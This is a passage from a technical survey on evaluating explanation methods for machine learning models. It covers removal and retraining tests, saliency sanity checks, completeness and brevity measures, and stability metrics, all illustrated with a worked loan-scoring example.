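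One repair is to have a generative model fill the removed region with realistic content, but Picard and colleagues explain why the result can be misleading. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the explanation correctly highlights the snow, the generative model will use the rest of the picture to fill the gap with more snow. The classifier's output will barely change, so the correct explanation will fail the test.

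Picard and colleagues instead compute a blank image separately for each model, by searching for one that brings the activity just before the model's final layer to zero. These images removed more information than the standard baselines while staying closer to the training data, which is a better trade-off but doesn't establish that the resulting ranking of methods is right. The search also isn't guaranteed to find the best image. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) still regenerates the input, but adds a useful control by deleting an equal amount of material at random.

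### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more expensive repair, ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels, say the top 30%, with a constant.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

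The new network has learned to treat the constant as uninformative, so a fall in accuracy should mean that useful information was removed. Better attributions produce larger falls.

Hooker and colleagues tested the worst possible feature ranking on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. When they removed features without retraining the model, accuracy fell early, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained, accuracy held until they had removed the 12 uninformative features. They then compared 18 variants of attribution on three image datasets, which took well over a thousand training runs. The basic methods did no better than a random choice of pixels.

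That result became well known, but ROAR does not quite measure correctness, because it tests a retrained model and the explanation describes the original. Suppose again that every customer's postcode has the same value as their income. P correctly gives income the highest score. If the lender removes income and retrains, the new model can use the postcode instead and lose no accuracy, so P looks worthless. Hooker and colleagues advise masking, before retraining, any features that the model is known to ignore. But when nobody can read the model, people need the explanation partly to find those features.

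A new network can even learn to predict the label from the shape of the removed region, such as the outline of a bird. ROAD ("remove and debias"), a 2022 successor, fills each gap with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels and skips the retraining. This saves a great deal of computation, but *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that the blending relies on the properties of images and does not carry over to other data.

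Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a fault that ROAR and ROAD share. Blurring a heatmap uses no knowledge of the model, so it cannot make the heatmap more informative about the model. Yet blurring heatmaps before the tests improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD, probably because blurring makes the tests remove pixels in clumps, and neighbouring pixels can no longer fill in for the missing ones. On a dataset of bird photographs, retrained accuracy was 71% after Song and colleagues removed a random half of the pixels and 28% after they removed a single random rectangle of the same area, though neither choice depended on the model. A random ranking of scattered pixels is therefore too easy a control for a method that produces smooth heatmaps.

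The best recent evidence on why explanations get such poor results under ROAR is *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025), which traces much of the problem to features with negative scores. For example, a network that sorts photographs of animals might treat fur as evidence for both cats and dogs, but more strongly for dogs. In dog photographs, fur gets a high score and ROAR removes it. In cat photographs, fur gets a negative score because it is stronger evidence for dogs, so ROAR leaves it in. Only the cats now have fur, and a retrained network can use it to identify them. Accuracy stays high, so the explanation scores poorly even though it described the original network correctly.

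Their remedy is to keep the highest-scoring features, remove the rest and measure how much accuracy remains. They also replace full retraining with fine-tuning, which briefly continues training the existing network. The fastest version adjusts only the final layer, using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the usual number of passes, and is 100 times faster than the same test with full retraining. Because the rest of the network stays frozen, the tested model also stays closer to the one being explained.

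On three small image datasets, Cai and colleagues reproduced the 2018 finding that common methods look worse than random under ROAR. In their own tests, Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the input, consistently came first. For the loan applicant, Integrated Gradients returns P. They count this ranking in favor of the new tests because theory had led them to expect it. The argument is partly circular, since an evaluator who could trust theory to rank the methods would hardly need the tests. It is more persuasive that the tests could also contradict their expectations, as they did on a larger network called SwinT, where Integrated Gradients did no better than random. The 2018 result therefore no longer supports a general claim that the basic methods are useless, but a method that does well on one network may still do badly on another.

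### Scrambling the model

An experimenter can avoid strange inputs by leaving the input alone and changing the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights, the numbers it had learned, with random ones. They started at the output layer and worked down until no learned weights remained, comparing the heatmap with the original at each stage. In a second version, they randomized a single layer at a time and left the others as trained. A heatmap that barely changes after all the weights have been randomized can't be describing what the network learned.

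Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same heatmap throughout. Its heatmaps were also among the closest to an edge detector's.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran the data randomization check on a network that had memorised more than 95% of its shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as if the network had learned what a zero looks like. Nauta and colleagues describe a reversed check for explanations that are part of the model, such as attention weights. The experimenter scrambles the explanation and sees whether the output changes.

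Nauta and colleagues call the weight check necessary but not sufficient for correctness, and we can see why in the loan model. Suppose scrambling changes the formula to a + 4b + 2ab. The Shapley values for the applicant change from (3.5, 2.5, 0) to (2, 5, 0), so the method passes. The recipes behind R and S fail because they still credit everything to income or to postcode. But a faulty program that computes Shapley values and then swaps income with savings also passes, because its output changes from (2.5, 3.5, 0) to (5, 2, 0), even though both outputs are wrong.

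A failure isn't always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the task. The researchers built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, so that networks trained on different tasks could be expected to focus on different parts of the image. Plain and guided backpropagation both passed on these images, so the check gave no reason to prefer one to the other.

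The result also depends heavily on how the experimenter measures similarity. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of a bird after they had scrambled several blocks of the network. The rank correlation with the original stayed high when they ignored plus and minus signs, but dropped to zero almost at once when they included the signs. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a similar split for the heatmaps built into its own image classifier. After full scrambling, the cosine similarity with the original was 0.963, where 1 means identical up to scale, but the overlap between the most important tenth of the image before and after was 0.109, about what chance would give. In the loan example, P's two sets of scores have a cosine similarity of 0.84 even though income and savings have changed places.

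*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather models, has a sensible way to decide how much an explanation should change when the model's weights are scrambled. It scrambled the weights with five random seeds, then compared the scrambled models' explanations with each other and with the trained model's. For a forecast of Hurricane Laura, the scrambled models' explanations always resembled each other more than they resembled the trained model's. The trained model's explanation must therefore depend partly on the learned weights, not just on the input and the network's design.

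Clear failures still occur. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) scrambled the last three layers of an image classifier, and the heatmaps from one of its own methods kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, so they hardly depend on those layers. The earlier layers kept their trained weights, so the test doesn't show that the method ignores the network as a whole.

### Models whose reasoning is known

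The most direct test is to explain a model that people can already read and compare the explanation with how the model works. Nauta and colleagues call this the *white box check*. Reading the loan formula is enough to reject S and to see that R leaves out savings. It can't settle the choice between P and Q, because that depends on what the numbers are supposed to mean. The check doesn't require removing any features, and its result doesn't depend on a similarity measure. However, readable models are small, and success on one kind of model may not carry over to another, as Integrated Gradients' collapse on SwinT suggests.

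The *controlled synthetic data check* extends the idea to opaque models by comparing explanations with the rule that generated the data. Nauta and colleagues describe a case in which researchers made artificial images of flowers that differed only in the colour of one part, and a correct heatmap had to highlight that part.

Nauta and colleagues advise reporting the network's accuracy as a sign that it has learned the intended rule, but high accuracy doesn't prove that it has. If postcode always equalled income in the lender's synthetic data, a network could get every score right by using postcode. A correct explanation, citing postcode, would then receive a lower mark than an incorrect one citing income. The designer can prevent this particular mistake by generating the features independently, but the data will then look less like those of real customers.

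## Completeness and compactness: how much is explained, and how briefly

An explanation can be correct and still leave out most of what matters. For example, a lender might accurately tell a loan applicant that income raised their score in its model, but not that the application would have failed without their savings. Compactness, or brevity, is mostly measured by counting, but researchers use "completeness" to mean at least three different things.

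### Reasoning, output and sum

*Reasoning-completeness*, which concerns the model's inner workings, is the harder to measure of the two kinds that Nauta and colleagues distinguish. P has less of it than the lender's printed formula, because P shows that income and savings matter but not that they interact. A surrogate may have none, since it only has to match the model's outputs. Full coverage isn't always useful. A list of every parameter in a neural network would also be fully reasoning-complete, but nobody could read it. Researchers mostly settle this kind of completeness by argument, when they choose a type of explanation. To quantify it, they need a model whose reasoning they already know.

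*Output-completeness*, which concerns only what the model returned, has many more tests. In the papers Nauta and colleagues examined, researchers measured output-completeness and coherence more often than any other property.

Some papers use "completeness" for a rule about attributions, which Subhash and colleagues list as *summation-to-delta*. The scores must add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline:

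φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x₀)

Here φ₁ to φ_d are the scores of the d features, x is the input and x₀ is the baseline. For the loan applicant the difference is 6 − 0 = 6. P, R and S all add up to 6, even though S gives all the credit to a feature that the model ignores. Q adds up to 7, even though each of its numbers exactly matches the drop in the model's score when that feature is removed. Obeying the sum rule is therefore no evidence that an explanation is true. The rule fixes only the total, not how it is divided among the features, and an analyst could make almost any set of random numbers obey it by rescaling them. The rule does let a reader treat the scores as shares of the difference. According to P, income accounts for 3.5 of the 6 points, but Q's numbers can't be read this way.

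A stricter rule, *sensitivity-n*, requires the scores in every group of n features to add up to the drop in the model's output when that group is removed. For groups of one, only Q satisfies it. For groups of two, removing income and savings lowers the output by 6 points, income and postcode by 4, and savings and postcode by 3. The only scores that match all three drops are 3.5 for income, 2.5 for savings and 0.5 for postcode, so here the rule forces the explanation to credit the postcode falsely with half a point. Subhash and colleagues note that attributions can satisfy sensitivity-n only if the model is linear around the input and the baseline, though researchers can still measure how far an attribution departs from the rule.

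In *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), Sokol and Flach use "completeness" in yet another sense, to mean how well an explanation generalises to other cases. They suggest measuring it by the share of cases to which the explanation applies. A rule that covers only applicants with savings would be less complete than one that covers all applicants.

### Keeping and deleting the explanation

Two simple tests of output-completeness treat an explanation as a set of features. In the *deletion check*, the experimenter removes the whole set from the input, and the model's decision should change. In the *preservation check*, the experimenter keeps the set and removes everything else, and the decision should stay the same. The deletion check is a single point on a deletion curve. The table applies both checks to the loan applicant, given that the lender approves scores of 5 or more.

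| Features in the explanation | Score without them | Deletion check | Score with only them | Preservation check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 | Pass | 3 | Fail |
| Savings | 3 | Pass | 2 | Fail |
| Postcode | 6 | Fail | 0 | Fail |
| Income and savings | 0 | Pass | 6 | Pass |
| All three | 0 | Pass | 6 | Pass |

Income alone passes the deletion check, because without it the score falls to 2 and the lender refuses the loan. It fails the preservation check, because income alone scores only 3. Income is therefore necessary for the approval but not sufficient. If the lender required only one of the two features and the applicant had both, income alone would pass preservation but fail deletion.

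The bottom row shows a weakness of both checks. Adding the postcode to income and savings makes the explanation worse but doesn't change either result. Nauta and colleagues give the extreme example of an explanation that highlights an entire image, which is output-complete even though its scores for individual pixels are probably wrong. One that highlights a single relevant pixel might be correct but is probably not output-complete. Readers therefore need to know the size of an explanation to interpret a pass.

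Like deletion curves, both checks also need a random control, and Nauta and colleagues recommend comparing the result with random deletions or preservations.

The preservation check usually tries only one replacement for the missing features, and another replacement might change the decision. Suppose an applicant has an income of 2 and savings of 1, for a score of 10. Keeping income alone gives 6, which is a pass. But if savings can be negative because some applicants are in debt, savings of −1 would give 6 − 2 − 2 = 2, which is a refusal. *FAME* (2026) handles this problem in neural networks by searching for any permitted change to the other features that would change the decision. If a verification program proves that no such change exists, the explanation is sufficient for every permitted value of those features. Failing to find a proof doesn't show that the explanation is insufficient,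 because some verifiers use loose bounds on the network's output and may fail to confirm a valid explanation.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness in text

For text, an explanation is often a *rationale*, a selection of words that supposedly led to the prediction. Researchers usually score rationales with two measures that Jay DeYoung and colleagues introduced in a benchmark called ERASER. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write them as

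sufficiency = s(full text) − s(rationale only)

comprehensiveness = s(full text) − s(text without the rationale)

where s is the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted for the full text. A good rationale has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. The direction is confusing, because a lower "sufficiency" means that the rationale is more nearly sufficient, and Subhash and colleagues rename the measure "(in)sufficiency" for this reason.

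Suppose a model gives a film review a 95% chance of being positive, and the review contains both "superb" and "loved". Given only the rationale "superb", the model might still predict 90%, a drop of 0.05, which is a good sufficiency score. If "superb" is removed, the model might predict 92% because "loved" is still there. That drop of 0.03 is a poor comprehensiveness score.

The two measures can rank the same rationales in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features and a score of 20. Keeping only features 2 and 3 gives a score of 7, and removing them leaves 5. Keeping only features 3 and 4 gives 6, and removing them leaves 1. The first pair is better on sufficiency and the second on comprehensiveness. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites a similar conflict between sufficiency and the fraction of important words that an experimenter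 must remove to flip the decision. The explanations that did best on the word-removal measure could have the worst sufficiency.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts arise because a rationale has no fixed meaning. A reader can take it to mean either that the prediction depends on the selected words or that those words are enough to support the prediction. Their explanation is convincing, so anyone who publishes a rationale should state which meaning they intend before choosing a score.

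Subhash and colleagues use comprehensiveness to test for false positives, which are features that the explanation lists but the model does not rely on. The test works only if the explanations compared are the same size. In the loan model, removing income and savings lowers the score by 6, while removing income and postcode lowers it by 4, so listing postcode instead of savings reduces comprehensiveness by 2. But adding postcode to an explanation that already lists income and savings changes neither sufficiency nor comprehensiveness.

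Turning an attribution into a rationale requires choosing a size, typically by taking the k highest-scoring words. DeYoung and colleagues reduce the influence of that choice by averaging over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words or word fragments. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), on hate speech detection, describes "soft" versions that avoid a cut-off by altering each word in proportion to its weight.

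Neither remedy makes the altered text resemble the training data, a problem that *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) raises for sufficiency. Short rationales are especially prone to this problem because the model has to classify a few words without the surrounding sentence.

### Agreement between a surrogate and the model

When the explanation is a surrogate, its agreement with the original model measures output-completeness but not correctness, as the surrogate that used postcode instead of income showed. Researchers report this agreement as the share of cases in which both make the same decision, or as the average gap between their scores.

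The two ways of reporting agreement can give different impressions. Suppose income and savings are each 0 or 1, so the lender has four kinds of customer, with scores of 0, 2, 3 and 6. An analyst could treat P as a surrogate with the formula 3.5a + 2.5b, which gives 0, 2.5, 3.5 and 6. The surrogate makes the same decision as the lender for all four kinds of customer, since only the last score reaches 5. But it is off by half a point on two of the four scores because it has no interaction term.

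Treating R the same way gives 6a, which wrongly approves customers who have income but no savings. If the four kinds of customer are equally common, R agrees with the lender on 75% of decisions. If only 2% of customers have income without savings, R agrees on 98%, but it is still wrong about every customer in that 2%. A high average can therefore hide a complete failure on a small group. Subhash and colleagues point out that analysts can count false positives and false negatives separately when one kind of error matters more, which would at least show that all of R's errors are wrongful approvals.

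Some researchers compare accuracies instead. If the model and its surrogate each predict repayment correctly for 90 of 100 customers, they may be wrong about the same 10 customers or about 20 different ones, so they could agree on anywhere from 80 to 100 customers. Nauta and colleagues recommend comparing the two sets of predictions directly.

### Measuring compactness

Anyone can make an explanation complete by including everything, so a completeness score needs to be reported with a measure of length. The most common measure is *size*, such as the number of features with non-zero scores, the number of rules in a list, or the average path length in a decision tree. *Sparsity* is size relative to the whole. For example, P uses two of three features and R uses one. For a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would alter the decision, researchers count how many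 features must change or measure by how much.

Counting treats a feature with a tiny score like one with a huge score. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use *entropy* to take the scores into account. They divide each score's absolute value by the total of the absolute values to get a share pᵢ, then compute

complexity = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The entropy of an attribution is 0 when one feature has all the credit and reaches its maximum when every feature has an equal share. An attribution of (98, 1, 1) gives credit to three features but has an entropy of only 0.11, while (3, 3, 0) gives credit to two and has an entropy of 0.69. Entropy therefore suits a reader who will ignore small scores, but not one who has to check every entry.

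Bhatt and colleagues also show that combining simple explanations can produce a complicated one. In the loan model, R and S each have an entropy of 0, but their average, (3, 0, 3), has an entropy of 0.69. Bhatt and colleagues propose two ways of combining explanations that keep the entropy of the result no higher than that of the simplest original explanation.

Subhash and colleagues describe *effective complexity*, a measure by An-phi Nguyen and María Rodríguez Martínez. It is the smallest number of top-ranked features that an analyst must keep for the model's output to stay within a chosen tolerance. The table uses a tolerance of zero and sets the other features to the baseline.

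| Attribution | Features named | Entropy | Effective complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0.68 | 2 |
| Q | 2 | 0.68 | 2 |
| R | 1 | 0 | 2 or 3 |
| S | 1 | 0 | 3 |

S is among the shortest by size and entropy but has the worst effective complexity, because it ranks the postcode first and an analyst must then keep every other feature too. R's effective complexity depends on how the analyst breaks the tie between savings and postcode. Size and entropy measure only the explanation, so a false explanation can score perfectly on both. Effective complexity avoids this problem, but it combines brevity with completeness, so a poor result doesn't show which of the two caused it.

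*Redundancy* is the overlap between parts of an explanation. For example, a rule list might check whether an applicant has savings, then check again inside a nested rule. For rule lists, Subhash and colleagues describe separate measures for the number of rules, the number of conditions, the length of the longest rule, and the number of features that appear in both an outer and an inner condition.

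All of these are proxies for the effort of reading an explanation. Subhash and colleagues define complexity as cognitive effort rather than size, but concede that the available formulas all measure size in some form, and that entropy may not match how people think about complexity. Size can be a poor proxy for effort. A heatmap with 5,000 highlighted pixels in the shape of a bird's head is easy to understand, while 50 pixels scattered over the image may convey nothing.

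One improvement is to count *cognitive chunks*, the distinct concepts a reader must hold in mind. By this measure, ten rules about income and savings may be simpler than five rules that each introduce a new concept. Someone still has to decide what qualifies as one concept, and the answer may differ between a loan officer and an applicant. Dembinsky and colleagues accept that only tests with people can measure whether an explanation is understandable, and treat brevity as a proxy.

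### Whether correctness and completeness are one property

Nauta and colleagues sum up correctness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth". Dembinsky and colleagues merge the two into fidelity, and whether they are right to do so depends largely on the form of the explanation.

An attribution gives every feature a number. R gives savings a 0, which is false, so R's omission is also an error. Dembinsky and colleagues are right that the two faults are hard to separate in this case. But a list that contains only "income" implies nothing about savings unless the reader assumes that the list is exhaustive, so it can be entirely correct and still incomplete. The same is true of rules and sentences. A framework that covers all these forms, as theirs does, loses information by merging correctness and completeness.

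American rules require a lender to tell a refused loan applicant the principal reasons. The official interpretation for credit scoring systems, quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, sets out two separate duties. The reasons must relate only to factors that the lender actually scored, and they must include every factor that was a principal reason.

An applicant with no income and no savings would score 0. A notice that named the postcode would break the first duty. A notice that named only income would be true, but an applicant who then found a job and reapplied would score 3 and be refused again. The second duty exists to prevent that kind of omission. The word "principal" limits this duty to the main reasons, so the notice doesn't have to give the whole formula.

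It is less clear whether completeness and compactness can be tested separately. For planning software, *Why Not?* (2026) defines three requirements for an explanation of why a plan leaves out an option. *Soundness* requires the cited constraints to be real constraints of the planner's model, with the status the explanation gives them. *Completeness* requires that the cited constraints together are enough to rule the option out, and *minimality* that no smaller set would be enough. A program can check each requirement because the planner's model is explicit. However, the tests are not fully separate, because the soundness test also checks that the cited constraints are enough together.

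Language models have no explicit list of constraints to check an explanation against, but *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) measures sufficiency, completeness and necessity separately for the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. It measures sufficiency by computing how uncertain a second model is about the answer given the written reasoning. This is closer to testing whether the reasoning supports the answer than whether the first model used it, so reasoning that makes a complete argument could score well even if it misdescribes how the first model reached its answer.

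### What brevity costs

In the loan model, completeness and compactness are only partly the "diametrical opposites" that Nauta and colleagues suggest they might be. With no features, the score is 0. The best single feature, income, recovers 3 of the 6 points, and income and savings together recover all 6. The third feature can therefore be dropped without losing completeness, but dropping savings as well loses half the score and the approval.

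Some explanation methods build in this trade-off. LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the original model's behaviour on similar inputs, minimises the sum of the simple model's error and a penalty, λ times its complexity. When features are removed one at a time, Q's average squared error is 0 and R's is 4.33. If complexity is the number of features named, Q's total is 2λ and R's is 4.33 + λ. R therefore has the lower total whenever λ is above 4.33, although the lender's model is the same. Whoever sets λ decides how much extra error to accept for a shorter explanation, and an applicant who sees only R cannot tell that this choice was made.

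Gilpin and colleagues propose evaluating a method along the whole curve from its simplest explanations to its most complete ones, rather than at one point. Nauta and colleagues describe a proposal by Bernease Herman to first make the explanation as correct and complete as possible and only then simplify it for the reader. That way, the researcher knows what the simplification left out.

Always giving the same number of reasons is riskier. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed explaining a refusal by computing Shapley values for the gap between the applicant and an approved reference customer, then naming the factors with the largest values. Suppose the lender uses (1, 1, 1) as the reference and always gives one reason. An applicant with neither income nor savings has values of 3.5 for income and 2.5 for savings, so the lender names only income. If the lender always gives two reasons,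 that applicant is told both, but an applicant who lacks only savings is given a second reason that contributed nothing to the refusal.

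## Consistency and continuity: when explanations should stay the same

Consistency and continuity concern how explanations compare with each other, whereas tests of correctness and completeness mostly judge one explanation at a time. If a lender explains the same refusal twice and gives different reasons, the applicant has grounds to doubt both. Researchers often call this quality "stability" or "robustness", but those words cover four separate requirements, and a method can meet one while failing another.

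### Four kinds of sameness

| What changes | What the explanation should do | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the method runs again on the same model and input | Stay the same | Consistency |
| The way the model is written, but not its output for any input | Stay the same | Consistency, though disputed |
| The random seed used in training | Stay the same if the new model reasons as the old one did | Consistency, though disputed |
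| The input, slightly | Change only slightly | Continuity |

Repeated runs can differ because many methods rely on random sampling. With more than a few features, a program can't try every order in which to add them, so it estimates Shapley values from a random sample of orders. For the loan applicant, a single order gives either (3, 3, 0) or (4, 2, 0), while the exact answer, P, is (3.5, 2.5, 0). Averaging 100 random orders usually gets within 0.1 of P. An analyst can get identical results on every run by fixing the *seed*, the number that starts the program's random number generator. The method then passes a test of repeated runs, but the sampling error remains, so a useful test has to vary the seed.

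A seed also sets a neural network's starting weights. Nauta and colleagues cite a proposal that networks with the same design but different training seeds should get the same explanations when they follow the same reasoning path. That condition is sensible but hard to apply, because checking whether two networks reason alike requires a correct explanation of each. Dembinsky and colleagues reject any demand for the same explanations across models that may reason differently. They do accept that explanations should withstand slight or malicious changes to one model, and they treat this as part of continuity.

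### Models that compute the same function

*Implementation invariance* requires that two models with the same output for every input get the same explanation. The surrogate that used postcode in place of income, 3c + 2b + bc, matched the lender's model on every existing customer, but its Shapley values for the applicant are (0, 2.5, 3.5) instead of (3.5, 2.5, 0). Each explanation is correct for its own formula, so giving both models the same explanation would be wrong for at least one. Implementation invariance doesn't require identical explanations here, because the two formulas give different outputs for an applicant whose postcode and income differ.

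A harder case is that the lender's formula can also be written as

f = (a + 2)(b + 3) − 6

which gives the same score as 3a + 2b + ab for every possible applicant. A method that only observes inputs and outputs can't tell the two versions apart, so apart from sampling error it meets the demand automatically. For methods that look inside the model, Nauta and colleagues cite an argument that implementation invariance is still desirable.

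Implementation invariance is a reasonable demand on explanations of a function, but not on explanations of a computation. An applicant who wants to know how income affects the score should not get different numbers because a programmer rearranged the formula. An engineer, however, may want to know which steps the program carries out. One version adds three terms, while the other multiplies two sums and subtracts 6, so the same list of steps would be false for one of them.

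Subhash and colleagues describe a test by Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues that exposes a related fault. The test adds a constant to the input while keeping the output unchanged. For example, the lender might store each income with 10 added and have the program subtract 10 before applying the formula. The applicant's score stays at 6, and income's gradient stays at 4. But some methods multiply the gradient by the stored value, so they would now credit income with 44 points instead of 4.

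### Measuring continuity

*Maximum sensitivity*, which Yeh and colleagues proposed, is the largest change in the explanation within a distance r of the input:

max ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖, over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

Here E(x) is the explanation for the input x, and ‖·‖ is the straight-line length of a vector. The *local Lipschitz estimate*, from David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola, divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input:

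max ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖, over the same x′ (except x itself)

Low values are good for both measures. In the loan model, the gradient explanation is (3 + b, 2 + a, 0). It changes from (4, 3, 0) at (1, 1, 1) to (3, 3, 0) at (1, 0, 1). The explanation and the input both move a distance of 1, so the ratio is 1. Any other change to income and savings gives the same ratio, because a rise in either one raises the other's gradient by the same amount. The local Lipschitz estimate is therefore 1 for any r, while maximum sensitivity equals r, so a reported maximum sensitivity means little without the radius.

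A limit on maximum sensitivity allows sudden jumps in the explanation if they are small enough, but a limit on the ratio rules out any jump. This is because the ratio grows without bound as two inputs on either side of a jump get closer together.

Doubling every number in an explanation doubles both measures, although the relative importance of the features hasn't changed. This makes it hard to compare methods that use different scales. *Relative stability*, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses proportional changes instead:

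max ‖(E(x) − E(x′)) / E(x)‖ / max(‖(x − x′) / x‖, ε)

The divisions inside the length signs are done separately for each feature, and ε is a small positive number that keeps the denominator above zero. When the applicant's savings fall from 1 to 0, income's gradient falls by a quarter, savings' gradient stays the same, and savings falls by 100%. The ratio is 0.25, but only if the analyst leaves out the postcode, whose gradient is zero both times and gives 0/0. In reverse, from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1, 1), savings rises from zero, so its proportional change is undefined. Short explanations contain many zeros, so this problem is common. Tiny scores also cause trouble, because a rise from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as a rise from 4 to 8.

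With all three measures, the experimenter must also choose the neighbourhood. If it is too large, it includes people who ought to get different explanations. The lender refuses a loan to the applicant at (1, 0, 1), who scores 3, but grants one to the applicant at (1, 1, 1), who scores 6. Nauta and colleagues' definition compares only inputs to which the model responds almost identically, so under that definition the ratio of 1 between these two applicants is not evidence of a fault. A neighbourhood can also contain impossible cases, such as a postcode of 1.1. Subhash and colleagues describe other kinds of neighbourhood, including one in which only a protected attribute, such as gender, varies. The explanation should then change only if the model responds to that attribute.

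The choice of distance between explanations can matter even more. At (1, 0, 1), income and savings tie with gradients of 3. Raising income by 0.01 puts savings ahead, while raising savings by 0.01 puts income ahead. The straight-line distance between the two resulting explanations is about 0.01, but their top features differ. If the lender's letters name only the top feature, two nearly identical applicants will get different reasons, and only a measure based on rank will detect the change.

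All three formulas use a maximum, so one unusual neighbour can determine the result, and a random search that misses it will make the method look more stable than it is. Bhatt and colleagues proposed the average change instead, which an experimenter can estimate without bias by sampling neighbours at random. The average suits ordinary measurement noise, while the maximum suits cases where someone might search for the worst neighbour. Subhash and colleagues discuss the danger that an attacker could imperceptibly alter a medical scan so that the heatmap moves away from a tumour while the model's diagnosis stays the same.

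### Explanations that ought to change

A method that returned (3, 2, 0) for every applicant and every model would have perfect consistency and continuity, but it would be useless because its output doesn't depend on the model it is supposed to explain. A constant explanation can still be correct. If the lender used the formula 3a + 2b, the gradient would correctly be (3, 2, 0) for every applicant. Both methods have a sensitivity of zero, so a stability score can't distinguish them.

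An explanation can also be too stable. Suppose the lender wants to explain the decision instead of the score, using 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. An applicant with an income of 1 and savings of 0.67 scores 5.01 and is approved. Removing either feature would reverse the decision, so the list of drops is (1, 1, 0). An applicant with the same income and savings of 0.66 scores 4.98 and is refused. Removing a feature doesn't change that, so the list is (0, 0, 0). The inputs differ by 0.01 and the explanations by about 1.41, a ratio of about 141. A method that smoothed out this jump would hide the threshold, which may be what a refused applicant most needs to know.

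Nauta and colleagues' definition of continuity requires explanations to be stable only where the model is. This condition deals with the threshold, but applicants with similar scores can still need different explanations. Suppose another lender's score is the larger of income and savings. Applicants at (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) both score 1.01, but the gradient is (1, 0) for the first and (0, 1) for the second. The jump is correct, because a small rise in income would help only the first applicant. Shapley values hardly change, from about (0.51, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.51), and they are also correct, because they divide up the whole score, while the gradient describes the effect of a small change.

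Agarwal and colleagues proposed *representation stability*, which divides the proportional change in the explanation by the proportional change in the network's internal activity. The measure therefore allows the explanation to change a lot when the network processes two similar inputs differently. Comparing changes in the explanation with changes in internal activity is closer to right than comparing them with the distance between inputs, but it requires access to the network's internals, and the experimenter still has to choose which activity to measure.

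Explanations can also change much more than the model's output does. For example, the output of the model x + 0.01 sin(100x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its gradient varies between 0 and 2. Where the gradient is 2, an explanation based on it implies that raising x by 0.5 will raise the output by 1, but the actual rise is about 0.5. Averaging the gradient over nearby points gives about 1, which is more stable and better predicts the effect of a change this large. Subhash and colleagues report that this kind of averaging can improve both stability and faithfulness. They warn that a strict limit on the local Lipschitz estimate would suppress changes in the explanation even where the model's prediction changes, and they recommend making explanations as stable as possible while requiring them to be faithful.

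Another argument for stability depends on what the reader wants to learn. An auditor of the lender's current model needs the truth about that model, even if next month's version will use other features. An economist who wants to know whether savings help people repay their loans is using the model as evidence about borrowers. If five equally accurate models trained with different seeds credit different features, the economist shouldn't treat any one explanation as a finding about borrowers. The explanation method may still be working perfectly, since each explanation could be correct for its own model. The economist should explain all five models and report the range of results. Agreement among the explanations would be better evidence about borrowers but still not proof, because all five models could have learned to use the postcode as a substitute for income.

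### The Explanation Reliability Index

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, combine several kinds of stability in an Explanation Reliability Index, or ERI. They start from four axioms:

- A small, non-malicious change to the input should change the explanation only slightly.
- If two features become redundant, merging them before computing the explanation should give the same result as merging them afterwards.
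- As the changes between versions of a model shrink and the explanations converge, the reliability score should approach 1.
- A small shift in the population of inputs should shift the average explanation only slightly.

The index is

ERI = 1 / (1 + Δ)

where Δ, the *drift*, is the average distance between the original explanation and the explanations after a change. No drift gives a score of 1. The loan applicant's gradient has a drift of 1 when savings fall to zero, so that single change gives a score of 0.5. There are separate scores for input noise, redundant features, new versions of the model, population shifts and successive points in a time series. Sengupta and colleagues allow an overall average but recommend reporting the lowest score with it, because an average can hide a severe failure. None of the scores covers repeated runs on an unchanged model and input.

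The redundancy axiom makes most sense for a reader who wants to learn about the world. Sengupta and colleagues give the example of a forecasting model that receives both the temperature and a measure of heating demand calculated from it. If adding the heating measure greatly changed an explanation, the explanation would be a poor guide to what drives electricity use. But they also say that two features carrying the same information should have interchangeable scores, and this can conflict with correctness. If every customer's postcode equals their income, the two features are redundant in the data, but the lender's formula uses only income. Giving them equal scores would mislead an auditor into thinking that the model uses postcodes.

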